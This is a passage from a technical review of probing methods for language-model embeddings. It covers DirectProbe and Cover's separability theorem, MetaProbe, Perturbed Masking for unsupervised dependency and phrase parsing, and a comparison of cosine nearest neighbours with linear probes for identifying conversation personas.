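The distances between labels also show which labels a classifier is likely to confuse. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of these distances into three equal parts and counted the best classifier's errors in each. Pairs of labels in the shortest third accounted for between 93% and almost 100% of the errors, depending on the task. For grammatical relations, the high share is partly explained by the fact that 928 of the 1,081 pairs were in that third. For semantic relations, 20 of the 45 pairs accounted for 93% of the errors.

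Label frequency may explain part of this result. A label with more examples tends to have a larger hull that is closer to its neighbours. It also appears more often in the test set, giving more chances for error. Comparing labels with similar numbers of examples would separate the effect of frequency from that of distance.

When an example's label differs from that of its nearest cluster, the annotation may be doubtful. In "our new mobile number", the annotators gave "our" a broad label for belonging, but its BERT-base embedding was near those of words marking a possessor. Under the guidelines, the possessor label applies only when the thing possessed can change hands and has monetary value, and a phone number is a borderline case. Zhou and Srikumar note that it is unclear whether BERT's embeddings reflect this distinction.

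### What the number of clusters measures

DirectProbe found exactly one cluster per label in 24 of the 25 combinations of task and model. The exception was RoBERTa-large on parts of speech, where it found 1,487 clusters for 17 labels. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that the best classifier for this model is not linear. But a neural network was the best part-of-speech classifier for all five models, including the four with 17 clusters, and RoBERTa-large needed the smallest network.

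The embeddings are also less tangled than the count of 1,487 clusters suggests. A linear SVM fits 99.97% of the 16,860 training tokens, so it gets only about five wrong. If its boundaries separate all the others, at most 39 clusters are needed. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, enough for one hyperplane to pass through all five misclassified tokens and miss the rest. The hyperplane divides each of the 17 labels into at most two groups, and no group's convex hull can contain a token that lies on it. The five tokens then form clusters of their own. Most of the 1,487 clusters would therefore result from the order in which the algorithm merges them. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that researchers could discard clusters of one or two points as noise, but they kept all clusters in their own experiments.

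Getting one cluster per label is also weak evidence in many cases, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate almost any small set of points. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling points allow a flat boundary to separate the two labels. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem for boundaries through the origin. DirectProbe's boundaries can lie anywhere, which has the same effect as adding one coordinate. For N points with d coordinates, the number of separable labellings is then

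$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

Every labelling of N points in d dimensions is separable if N is at most d + 1. With more points, the share of separable labellings stays close to 100% until N approaches 2d, then drops quickly. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes this threshold, which becomes sharper as d grows.

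The next table applies the theorem to Zhou and Srikumar's tasks, a calculation they did not make. The preposition-role task has 4,282 training examples and 46 labels, an average of 93 examples per label and 186 per pair of labels.

| Task (BERT-base) | Coordinates | Examples in an average pair of labels | Threshold, 2(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 768 | 186 | 1,538 |
| Preposition function | 768 | 214 | 1,538 |
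| Part of speech | 768 | 1,984 | 1,538 |
| Semantic relation | 1,536 | 1,600 | 3,074 |
| Grammatical relation | 1,536 | 1,791 | 3,074 |

For both preposition tasks, the average pair has fewer than 769 examples, so a flat boundary could separate them under any labelling. The two pair tasks are also far enough below the threshold that almost every random labelling would be separable. Only part of speech exceeds the threshold. Random tags for that task would almost never be separable, so BERT-base's 17 clusters are evidence that its vectors are organised by part of speech.

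These are averages, and the labels differ in size. Two common preposition roles could together have far more than 186 examples, and the theorem might then not guarantee a boundary between them. Cover's formula also weights every labelling equally, including those that divide the points evenly. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) gives a more general formula that allows for classes of unequal size.

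Zhou and Srikumar (2021) provide a further check in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, where they apply DirectProbe to five sizes of BERT. The accuracies in this table come from trained networks with two hidden layers.

| Model | Coordinates | Part-of-speech clusters (17 labels) | Accuracy | Preposition-role clusters (46 labels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 3,936 | 90.76 | 46 | 58.38 |
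| BERT-mini | 256 | 2,429 | 93.81 | 46 | 68.05 |
| BERT-small | 512 | 17 | 94.26 | 46 | 74.22 |
| BERT-medium | 512 | 17 | 94.40 | 46 | 76.28 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 17 | 93.39 | 46 | 74.49 |

The number of clusters is more closely related to the number of coordinates and examples than to accuracy. BERT-tiny's embeddings form one cluster for each preposition role, but a network trained on them predicts only 58% of unseen roles correctly. For part of speech, BERT-mini has 2,429 clusters and BERT-base has 17, yet a classifier trained on BERT-mini's embeddings is more accurate.

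Real embeddings may be harder to separate than Cover's theorem implies, because the theorem assumes that points are in general position and embeddings are not. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that this assumption usually fails when data lie close to lower-dimensional surfaces. They divide such data into parts and find that the threshold is twice the number of dimensions that the smallest part spans. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of probes for truthfulness, reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for vectors with 8,192 coordinates. If BERT's vectors had only 100 usable coordinates, random labels would be separable about 88% of the time for the average pair of preposition roles and about 21% for the average pair of functions.

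A low effective dimensionality means that most of the variation lies along a few directions. DirectProbe can still use the remaining directions to separate labels, because its linear program accepts a gap of any width. However, the labels are not always separable. Zhou and Srikumar's second study included a task that sorts questions into 50 types, with an average of 109 examples per type. DirectProbe grouped BERT-base's embeddings for this task into 162 clusters rather than one per type. Uneven label sizes or near-identical questions with different labels may be the cause.

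A direct test would be to shuffle the labels among the training examples, keeping the number of examples per label the same, and run DirectProbe again. The original result of 46 clusters would be informative about language if the shuffled preposition roles formed hundreds of clusters, but not if they also formed 46. Neither study reports this control.

Shuffling labels is common for trained probes, but researchers usually measure its effect on unseen examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b, for a task with three possible answers. Real labels gave accuracies from 69% to 91%, and shuffled labels gave 33.2% on average, about the same as guessing. A classifier can fit shuffled training labels perfectly and still score at chance on new examples, so measuring accuracy on unseen examples would not test the cluster count.

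Nearest-cluster accuracy is better evidence than separation of the training data because it is measured on unseen examples. BERT-base reaches 76.58% on preposition roles, which separating the training data would not produce by itself. But the clusters contain labelled words, so the method can still benefit from recognising a familiar preposition, which control tasks are meant to detect.

### Do larger distances mean better embeddings?

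Zhou and Srikumar's first study also compared BERT-base's last layer before and after fine-tuning on each of the five tasks.

| Task | Minimum distance before | Minimum distance after | Ratio | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 5.4 | 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 8.1 | 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 2.6 | 95.95 |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 | 4.734 | 11.2 | 90.03 |
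| Grammatical relation | 0.345 | 1.075 | 3.1 | 94.82 |

The best classifier's accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 points in each case. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning pushes the labels apart and so enlarges the version space.

Longer vectors would also produce larger distances. If all the coordinates in the noun and verb example doubled, the minimum distance would rise from 2 to 4. The clusters and the nearest cluster to each point would stay the same, and the set of workable boundaries would change only in scale. The first study doesn't report vector lengths or divide the distances by the spread of the points, so we can't rule out this explanation from its table alone. The same problem affects comparisons between layers and between models.

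The second study shows that length cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou and Srikumar found that the centroids of the labels moved in different directions and by different amounts during fine-tuning. In early layers, the labels moved slightly and mostly together. In late layers, they moved much further. The distances between labels in late layers still had a correlation above 0.5 with their original values, but multiplying every vector by the same number would have kept this correlation at 1.

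They also fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and measured the gaps for another. Each row below shows how the distance between each of the 40 preposition functions and its nearest neighbour changed.

| Fine-tuned on | Distances that grew | Distances that shrank | Average change | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
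| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Roles and functions are related, so training on one helps with the other. Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in a single category, and training on it pulled the functions together. Lengthening all the vectors uniformly could not make some distances grow and others shrink, but it could still account for part of the increase in the first study. Dividing each distance by the average spread within a label would show how much.

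Fine-tuning also has less effect on new examples than on the ones used for training. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between all pairs of labels in the training set and in the test set, then correlated the two sets of distances. After fine-tuning, the correlation for BERT-base fell from 0.84 to 0.57 on preposition functions and from 0.97 to 0.70 on parts of speech. It fell furthest for BERT-small on preposition functions, from 0.82 to 0.44, the only case where fine-tuning lowered accuracy (from 86.26% to 85.08%). Wide gaps between training examples therefore make the model look better at separating new examples than it is.

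Fine-tuning sharply reduced the number of clusters wherever that number had been high, but the reduction had little connection with accuracy. In BERT-tiny, the number of clusters for preposition functions fell from 402 to 40, while accuracy rose by only 0.26 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

### MetaProbe: predicting what classifiers will do

DirectProbe's nearest-cluster rule uses only one property of the clusters. In *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) asked which properties best predict trained classifiers' decisions. For each combination of dataset and model, they trained 1,010 classifiers, from linear probes to networks with two hidden layers, and recorded how many assigned each label to a given point.

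The accuracy of the 1,010 classifiers had a standard deviation of between 0.26 and 2.19 points, even though they included 101 different designs. A range of almost 8 points for a single design is therefore an extreme case.

MetaProbe is a linear model that scores each of the ten clusters nearest to a point. Its inputs describe the cluster (its size, for example), the point's distance from it, and how the boundaries around the cluster would move if the point joined it. Zhou and Srikumar trained MetaProbe on artificial points between real embeddings to predict the votes of the 1,010 classifiers. Its weights are fitted, so it isn't parameter-free.

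In the most demanding test, MetaProbe was trained on five datasets with the two RoBERTa models, then applied to five other datasets with ELMo and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The new tasks included recognising scientific terms and classifying questions about flights. MetaProbe beat a single nearest neighbour in nine of ten cases. It beat a linear probe in only two, but was never more than 3.5 points behind, even though the linear probes, unlike MetaProbe, had been trained on the new datasets.

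Zhou and Srikumar take this as evidence that classifiers rely on similar geometric patterns in different tasks and models. The scores support the claim only indirectly, because they measure how well MetaProbe's answers match the correct labels. Two methods with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a better measure would be the share of points on which MetaProbe agrees with most of the classifiers.

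The inputs that measure how much the boundaries move have the largest weights. A classifier is unlikely to give a point a label if adding the point to that label's cluster would shift the boundaries a lot, even when the cluster is close. A nearest-neighbour rule doesn't take this shift into account. Individual weights are harder to interpret. Zhou and Srikumar expected classifiers to be less likely to assign a label when the point could not join its cluster without causing an overlap, but the input for this condition has a positive weight of 5.77. This weight probably offsets the boundary inputs, which take their highest value in the same situation.

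### DirectProbe on code models

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, applied DirectProbe to language models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters trained on code. They tested whether pairs of vectors reveal relations in Python programs, such as whether the value of one variable comes from another. DirectProbe usually found more clusters than labels, often about twice as many. Anand and colleagues concluded that the models encode these relations non-linearly and that a simple probe is not enough to study them.

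Their own cluster sizes cast doubt on this for the variable task, which has three labels and 3,600 training pairs. For five of the seven models listed, DirectProbe found four clusters in the last layer, including one with a single pair. One unusual or mislabelled pair is enough to produce that result. The evidence is better for distance in the program's syntax tree, where CodeBERT has ten clusters for five labels and each cluster contains at least 178 pairs. But RoBERTa-large's result on parts of speech shows that a few stray examples can also break up large groups.

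Anand and colleagues also conclude that the larger models encode less about code than the smaller ones, partly because the larger models had lower nearest-cluster accuracy. All their tasks involve pairs of vectors, and in Zhou and Srikumar's tests on such tasks, nearest-cluster accuracy was well below that of trained classifiers. Training a probe on the same data would show whether the larger models lack the information or arrange it in a way that Euclidean distance doesn't capture.

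There appears to be no published DirectProbe study of a language model from 2025 or 2026. The size of current models would also make the cluster count harder to interpret. For embeddings with 8,192 coordinates, Cover's threshold for two labels is 16,386 examples, although a low effective dimensionality could reduce it. Zhou and Srikumar report that DirectProbe becomes extremely slow with more than 20,000 training examples in total. For most tasks with several labels, it could not process enough data for one cluster per label to be very informative. Nearest-cluster accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on examples outside the training set.

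## Perturbed Masking: measuring how words affect one another's embeddings

Perturbed Masking, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes a sentence and measures how far an embedding moves, whereas similarity ranking and DirectProbe compare embeddings from intact sentences. Perturbed Masking gives a number for every ordered pair of words. Wu and colleagues used these numbers to build grammatical trees without training a parser.

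### Hiding one word, then two

Google trained BERT to predict hidden words. The training procedure picked 15% of the tokens in each text and replaced most of them with a special mask token. BERT computes a vector at a masked position too, and this vector reflects what the rest of the sentence suggests about the missing word. To measure the effect of word j on word i:

1. Replace word i with the mask token, run the sentence through BERT and record the vector at position i.
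2. Replace word j as well, run the sentence again and record the new vector at position i.
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

In symbols, where $x\setminus\{x_i\}$ is the sentence with word i masked and H gives the vectors,

$$f(x_i,x_j)=\big\|H(x\setminus\{x_i\})_i-H(x\setminus\{x_i,x_j\})_i\big\|$$

Both runs hide word i because, if it were visible, its identity would account for much of its vector regardless of word j. A large distance means that BERT's predictions about word i depend heavily on word j.

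A sentence of n words needs n inputs with one masked word and n(n − 1)/2 with two. For 20 words, that is 20 + 190 = 210 inputs. An input with words i and j masked is enough for measuring both the effect of j on i and the effect of i on j, because the model produces a vector at each position. The two effects usually differ, so the full table of effects, which Wu and colleagues call an impact matrix, is not symmetric.

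One of the paper's examples contains the clause "this will be a little different". Masking "different" strongly changes the vectors of the words before it, and linguists treat "different" as the head of this clause, the word on which the others depend. This pattern suggested that a word's head might be the word whose masking changes its vector the most.

### From a matrix to a tree

In a dependency tree, every word except the root has one head. The matrix below uses invented numbers for the sentence "Old books lose value". Each cell shows how much the row word's vector changes when the column word is also masked.

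| | Old | books | lose | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | – | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| **books** | 6 | – | 4 | 2 |
| **lose** | 1 | 4 | – | 5 |
| **value** | 1 | 3 | 6 | – |

The root is "lose". A parsing algorithm picks the tree with the highest total, because choosing the largest number in each remaining row would make "books" the head of "Old" and "Old" the head of "books", a loop that never reaches the root. If "Old" depends on "books", and "books" and "value" depend on "lose", the total is 7 + 4 + 6 = 17. Reversing the link between "Old" and "books" and attaching "Old" to "lose" gives 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. The algorithm picks the tree with 17, which is the one a linguist would draw.

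Wu and colleagues tried two such algorithms. Eisner's algorithm considers only trees whose links do not cross when drawn above the sentence, while the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm allows crossing links.

To find phrases, Perturbed Masking splits the sentence from the top down. A good split leaves large average effects inside each part and small ones between the parts. Splitting the example after "books" gives averages of 6.5 and 5.5 inside the two parts and 2.1 between them. Splitting after "Old" gives 4.0 inside the longer part and 2.8 between the parts, and splitting after "lose" gives 3.8 and 3.0. The best split is therefore "Old books" and "lose value". The method then splits each part again until only single words remain.

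### Dependency trees and their baselines

These algorithms return a tree for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so the results mean little without baselines. Wu and colleagues ran the same procedure on a BERT with random weights to show how much the algorithm contributes without any language training. As a second baseline, they linked every word to the next or previous one, which requires no model.

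The test sentences came from PUD, a set of 1,000 English sentences with annotated trees, and WSJ10, a set of 7,422 short sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each score is the percentage of words assigned the correct head.

| | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Link each word to the previous one | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Link each word to the next one | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT, vector distance, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
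| BERT, vector distance, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| BERT, prediction probability, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |

The 31.5-point gap between trained and untrained BERT on PUD must come from training, but a model could gain most of those points by learning that neighbouring words matter, without learning any grammar. The next-word baseline is therefore the stricter comparison, and the best version of the method beats it by only 6.7 points on PUD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations they recovered are mostly simple and local.

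That lead also depends on choices outside BERT. The score on PUD falls below the baseline when crossing links are allowed. Links in English sentences rarely cross, so Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossing, adds information about English that did not come from the matrix. The human-annotated root, which the baselines also get, may slightly raise all the scores.

Measuring the effect by probability instead of vector distance also puts the PUD score just below the baseline. The effect is then the drop in the probability that BERT assigns to the original word i when word j is masked too. The score may be lower because this probability doesn't reflect BERT's other predictions at that position. For example, masking a verb might change which kinds of noun BERT predicts as its object, while the actual noun remains improbable either way. The vector distance would reflect that change. However,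 it also reflects changes unrelated to grammar, and coordinates that vary widely can dominate it, as they can dominate cosine similarity.

### Phrases

The top-down method scored 42.1 F1 on section 23 of the Penn Treebank (PTB23), a standard test set of annotated newspaper sentences. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of annotated phrases found. Always branching right, which groups each word with everything after it, scored 39.8. Wu and colleagues built a preference for right branching into their method to make the comparison with earlier parsers fair, since those parsers had one too. Without this preference, the method's score falls by 0.9 points, which leaves it 1.4 points ahead of always branching right.

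The overall scores are close, but the two methods find different phrases. The table shows the percentage of each type that they recover.

| | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed Masking | 44.6 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| Always branch right | 25.0 | 71.8 | 42.4 | 68.8 |

English verb phrases and subordinate clauses often run to the end of the sentence, so right branching finds them automatically, but noun phrases often end earlier. So BERT's advantage on noun phrases is better evidence of grammatical information than the small difference in F1.

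### Is disagreement an error?

Reviewers objected that the trees matched the human annotation only slightly better than simple baselines did. Wu and colleagues replied that the method does not fit BERT's trees to a human annotation scheme, so a mismatch does not show that BERT lacks syntax. They regard their scores as a lower bound on what an unsupervised method can recover from BERT.

In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the annotation marked "Sunday" as the head. Another established annotation scheme also treats "on" as the head. If many errors are of this kind, ignoring the direction of links should help BERT more than the baseline, and it does. On PUD, BERT's score rises to 52.1 and the baseline's to 39.9. A looser measure, which also accepts a link to the head's own head, gives BERT 69.6 and the baseline 41.2.

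This supports their reply for one class of disagreements. But one could use the same reply to excuse almost any wrong tree as BERT's "natural" syntax, so it needs a test that does not rely on annotated trees. Wu and colleagues ran such a test using a sentiment classifier that gives more weight to words near the topic in a dependency tree. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the classifier should connect "great" with the salads. This time they used the matrix to choose the root, picking the word that the others affect most in total.

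| Source of distances | Laptop reviews, accuracy | Restaurant reviews, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trees from BERT | 75.99 | 81.21 |
| Trees from a trained parser (spaCy) | 76.08 | 80.98 |
| Word order only | 75.23 | 81.12 |
| Chain of neighbouring words | 74.39 | 80.82 |

BERT's trees worked about as well as the parser's. However, the parser's trees were hardly better than word order, and slightly worse on restaurants, so this task is a weak test of whether BERT's trees are as good as conventional syntax.

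Later work has used the matrix for practical tasks without testing whether it matches a linguist's tree. *Does syntax matter?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa for the same kind of sentiment task, and *Language Model as an Annotator* (2023) used it to find meaningful phrases. In *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2022) used it to revise sentences. Their system tends to edit the words that affect their neighbours least, on the assumption that such words fit poorly.

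### The structure of documents

Wu and colleagues also applied the same procedure to longer units. They masked whole clauses or similar spans in scientific abstracts, averaged the vectors in each span and built a tree of the relations between spans, without supplying the root. In these trees, 34.4% of the links were correct, compared with 6.3% for untrained BERT. Simply linking each span to the previous one scored higher, at 41.5%, and a supervised parser had reached 57.6%.

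Almost all of BERT's success came from adjacent spans, where its accuracy was 63.8%. When there was one span between the two, the best version scored 7.3% and untrained BERT scored 7.5%. These results are evidence that BERT relates neighbouring clauses, but they provide little evidence that it represents the structure of a document.

### Do words that predict each other belong together?

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used the same double masking to ask a more specific question: whether words that predict each other tend to be grammatically linked. They measured the effect of word j on word i as

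$$\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x\setminus\{x_i\})}{p(x_i\mid x\setminus\{x_i,x_j\})}$$

This is a log ratio, so a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.09. Wu and colleagues' probability version would score these drops as 0.009 and 0.81.

Hoover and colleagues built trees for 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, ignoring the direction of links. BERT got 46% of the links right, XLNet 45% and DistilBERT 48%, while a baseline that simply linked neighbouring words got 49%. For links between words that were not neighbours, the large version of BERT found 13%, barely more than the 10% found by random trees. Results in other languages varied. Multilingual BERT did better than the neighbour baseline in German (46% to 42%) but worse in Korean (49% to 58%).

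Hoover and colleagues also tested whether the words themselves were obscuring the grammar. They used a trained probe to measure how well one word predicts another's part of speech, but this did not improve the trees. A model trained to reconstruct syntax trees also did no better than similar models without that training. They conclude that statistical dependence, as these models capture it, is a poor guide to grammatical dependence.

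*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues that the effect should be averaged over the words that could plausibly fill the two positions, because a grammatical link constrains all of them, not just the pair in the sentence. The words are sampled from BERT's predictions. On sentences of up to ten words, averaging raised the score from 52.4 to 58.7, compared with 54.1 for the neighbour baseline. On 200 longer sentences, the averaged version scored 50.6 and the baseline 47.7.

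The lead is small, but some of the correct links join words that aren't adjacent. The averaged method found 59% of links between verbs and their direct objects, compared with 30% for the baseline. Some of its errors also reflect real dependencies. In one sentence it linked "or" to "either", which predict each other, while the annotation attached "or" to one of the alternatives.

On the PUD sentences, ignoring the direction of dependencies, Hoover and colleagues' log ratio scored 43 and Wu and colleagues' vector distance scored 52. The studies used different versions of BERT, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. Even the neighbour baseline differs, at 42 in one study and 40 in the other, probably because the studies prepared the data differently.

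### Better results from masking whole phrases

In *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, Li and Lu (2023) reran Wu and colleagues' phrase parser on the large version of BERT and on two sizes of RoBERTa. The scores ranged from 41.3 to 42.9, close to the original 42.1. Either these models contain similar amounts of information about phrases, or the method limits what researchers can recover.

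Li and Lu tested each possible phrase with three changes that linguists use to identify phrases: replacing it with a single mask token, masking everything around it, and moving it to the start or end of the sentence. These changes should disturb the vectors relatively little if the word sequence is a real phrase. A parsing algorithm then chose the tree with the least total disturbance.

On PTB23, this raised the score for the base version of BERT from 42.1 to 49.0 without changing the model. Recovery of noun phrases rose from 45% to 65%, but recovery of verb phrases fell from 47% to 39%. The higher overall score shows that Wu and colleagues were right to call their result a lower bound. Li and Lu's parser trails the best trained unsupervised grammar in their comparison, which scored 55.2. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) reports 76.9 for a large language model prompted to write out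 the trees, but prompting tests the model's answers and does not show how its embeddings encode phrases.

### Testing one link at a time

Researchers can also use the matrix to answer narrower questions, without a parsing algorithm or a root. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compared all of RoBERTa's predicted probabilities at position i before and after masking word j. They tested sentences such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", where "so" belongs with the second "that". In all 31 sentences, "so" had its strongest link with the correct "that", including one with five clauses beginning with "that". The nearest candidate was often wrong, so a preference for neighbours cannot explain this result.

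The result does not require an enormous amount of training text. In *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain repeated the test on eight models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The models chose the correct "that" in 68% to 94% of the sentences.

Rozner and colleagues also found cases in which the size of an effect misleads. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" and "hammer" affect each other because their meanings are related, although neither depends on the other grammatically. An effect can also be misleadingly small when a sentence contains two clues to the same word. In "My favorite band is Green Day", masking "band" changes the predictions for "Green" and "Day". In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", the effect disappears because "concert" still suggests the name when "band" is masked. Masking one word at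 a time cannot reveal a dependence when another word provides the same clue, so a small effect is weak evidence that two words are unrelated.

### Decoders and diffusion models

Decoders such as GPT and Llama are harder to test in this way. Masking a word can change only the vectors at its own position and later ones, so half of the matrix is empty. Decoders also aren't trained with a mask token, so the researcher has to delete the word or insert an unfamiliar substitute. However, only word j needs masking, because the vector just before word i is already a prediction of word i and doesn't depend on it.

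*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 with BERT by replacing words with the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, and measuring how two words jointly affect the prediction of a third. Two words have zero interaction if hiding both changes the output by exactly the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone. In both models, the distance between the words in the sentence had the largest influence on their interaction. Among pairs at the same distance, words that were closer in the dependency tree interacted more, and this relation was stronger in BERT. This may be because GPT-2 relies less on syntax, or because the two models respond differently to padding tokens in the middle of a sentence.

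*Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) disturbs a model by briefly training it on one altered example, such as "A duck quacks" with "glam" in place of "duck", instead of by masking words. It then measures which other sentences this affects. The method changes the model's weights, so it is not parameter-free, but it makes no assumption about distances between vectors. It also passes the untrained-model test. Trained models distinguished the "-er" of "teacher" from that of "taller" with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.89, while untrained models scored 0.51 to 0.54, close to guessing. Even so, Rozner and Shain used a decoder only for a test in which the preceding words were sufficient, and used masked models for word endings and senses.

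Masking also suits diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. They generate text faster if they fill several positions at once, but words that depend on each other may then clash. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a matrix much like Wu and colleagues', containing the expected change in the prediction at one masked position when the word at another is revealed. The model can then fill positions together when they have little effect on one another. *DAPD* (2026) estimates the dependencies from attention instead. Comparing such a matrix with annotated trees would extend Wu and colleagues' test to a newer type of model, and the matrix would not have the gaps that a decoder leaves.

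## Direct comparisons with trained classifiers

When a similarity test and a trained probe use the same hidden states, any difference between their scores comes from the tests, not the model. DirectProbe's nearest-cluster accuracy almost matched that of the best trained classifiers on single words. Nearest neighbours by cosine similarity can be much less accurate, even when a linear probe predicts the property well.

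### Thirty personas in three models

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on conversations. They wrote 30 personas that varied in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Each persona had its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B each held four conversations per persona on each of five topics, such as hobbies and financial advice. This gave 600 conversations per model, each with 15 replies.

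For each reply, Sun and colleagues stored the vector of the last token before the model began to answer. This vector can reflect everything earlier in the conversation, including the system prompt. They tried to identify the persona from the vector, testing only on conversations the method had not seen. The table gives AUCs, averaged over the personas, for the deepest layer studied in each model.

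| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine kNN, ten neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine kNN, 10-dimensional subspace chosen with labels | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine kNN, 10-dimensional PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The linear probe beats cosine kNN by about 0.2 in every model. For the fourth row, Sun and colleagues took the trained probe's weights, which have one row per persona, and kept the ten directions that account for most of the variation among those rows. Running kNN on these ten dimensions recovers between 59% and 69% of the gap. Running it on the top ten principal components of the vectors, shown in the last row, does slightly worse than using the full vectors, and using up to 50 components did not help either. The persona information therefore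 lies in a few directions other than those with the most variation. Sun and colleagues needed a trained probe to find these directions, so the fourth row is not a parameter-free result.

Two details of the procedure favour the linear probe. First, it used standardised coordinates, while the cosine test used raw ones. Centring and all-but-the-top did not help the cosine test, but Sun and colleagues did not try standardising, which had worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel. Second, with ten neighbours, kNN gives no votes to at least 20 of the 30 personas. If the right persona is among them, the vector ties with most of the others, and each tie counts as half in the AUC. A probe gives every persona a graded score, so it can get credit for a near miss. All three kNN rows have this handicap, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

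### Why nearest neighbours miss a small difference

A property can be easy to read from a vector and still have little effect on the vector's nearest neighbours. Suppose the first coordinate is always 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and another 100 coordinates contain independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, and a linear probe with enough training examples can learn to ignore the others.

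The squared distance between two vectors x and y is

$$\|x-y\|^2=(x_1-y_1)^2+\sum_{j=2}^{101}(x_j-y_j)^2$$

Each of the 100 noise terms averages 2 and has a variance of 8, so the squared distance between two nouns averages 200, with a standard deviation of √800, or about 28. For a noun and a verb, the first coordinate adds 2² = 4, which raises the average to 204. The standard deviation is about seven times this difference. If we pick one noun and one verb at random, the noun is closer than the verb to another noun only 55% of the time. Cosine similarity has the same problem. It averages about 0.01 for two nouns and −0.01 for a noun and a verb, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

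A kNN classifier does somewhat better because it picks the closest of many examples. With 100 examples per class, one neighbour gives the right answer about 63% of the time and ten neighbours about 72%. Comparing a vector with the two class centroids is right about 92% of the time. Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in each coordinate from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the first coordinate unchanged. The gap between the two squared distances is still 4, but its spread is now only about 2.8. The result depends heavily on the number of examples:

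| Examples per class | Nearest-centroid accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

The example also reproduces the dialogue study's other results. Centring does nothing, because the overall average is already zero. PCA doesn't favour the first coordinate, because its variance is 1, the same as that of every noise coordinate. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, PCA would discard the first coordinate before any other. A subspace chosen with labels would keep it. With the first coordinate and nine of the others, the gap is still 4, but the spread falls from 28 to 8.5.

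The example suggests that centroids could close much of the gap without a trained probe. However, real hidden states are not independent noise, and Sun and colleagues do not propose a mechanism. They did not test centroids, but their data would allow a direct test.

### How far the dialogue result extends

Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on SST-5, a set of single sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, and compared the results with those for the five emotions in their personas. In the conversations, the subspace chosen with labels raised the kNN score by 0.095 to 0.154. On SST-5, it changed the score by −0.024 for Llama, +0.013 for Qwen and −0.063 for Mistral. Their linear probe still beats cosine kNN on SST-5 by 0.03 to 0.09, so only the benefit of the subspace disappears there, although Sun and colleagues describe the mismatch itself as absent.

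Both settings have the same number of classes, but the conversations supply about 9,000 vectors, many from the same conversation, while SST-5 supplies 1,000 independent sentences with no system prompt. When Sun and colleagues cut the conversation data to about 1,000 vectors, the gains shrank to between 0.046 and 0.081, so sample size does not fully explain the contrast. They do not attribute it to any single cause.

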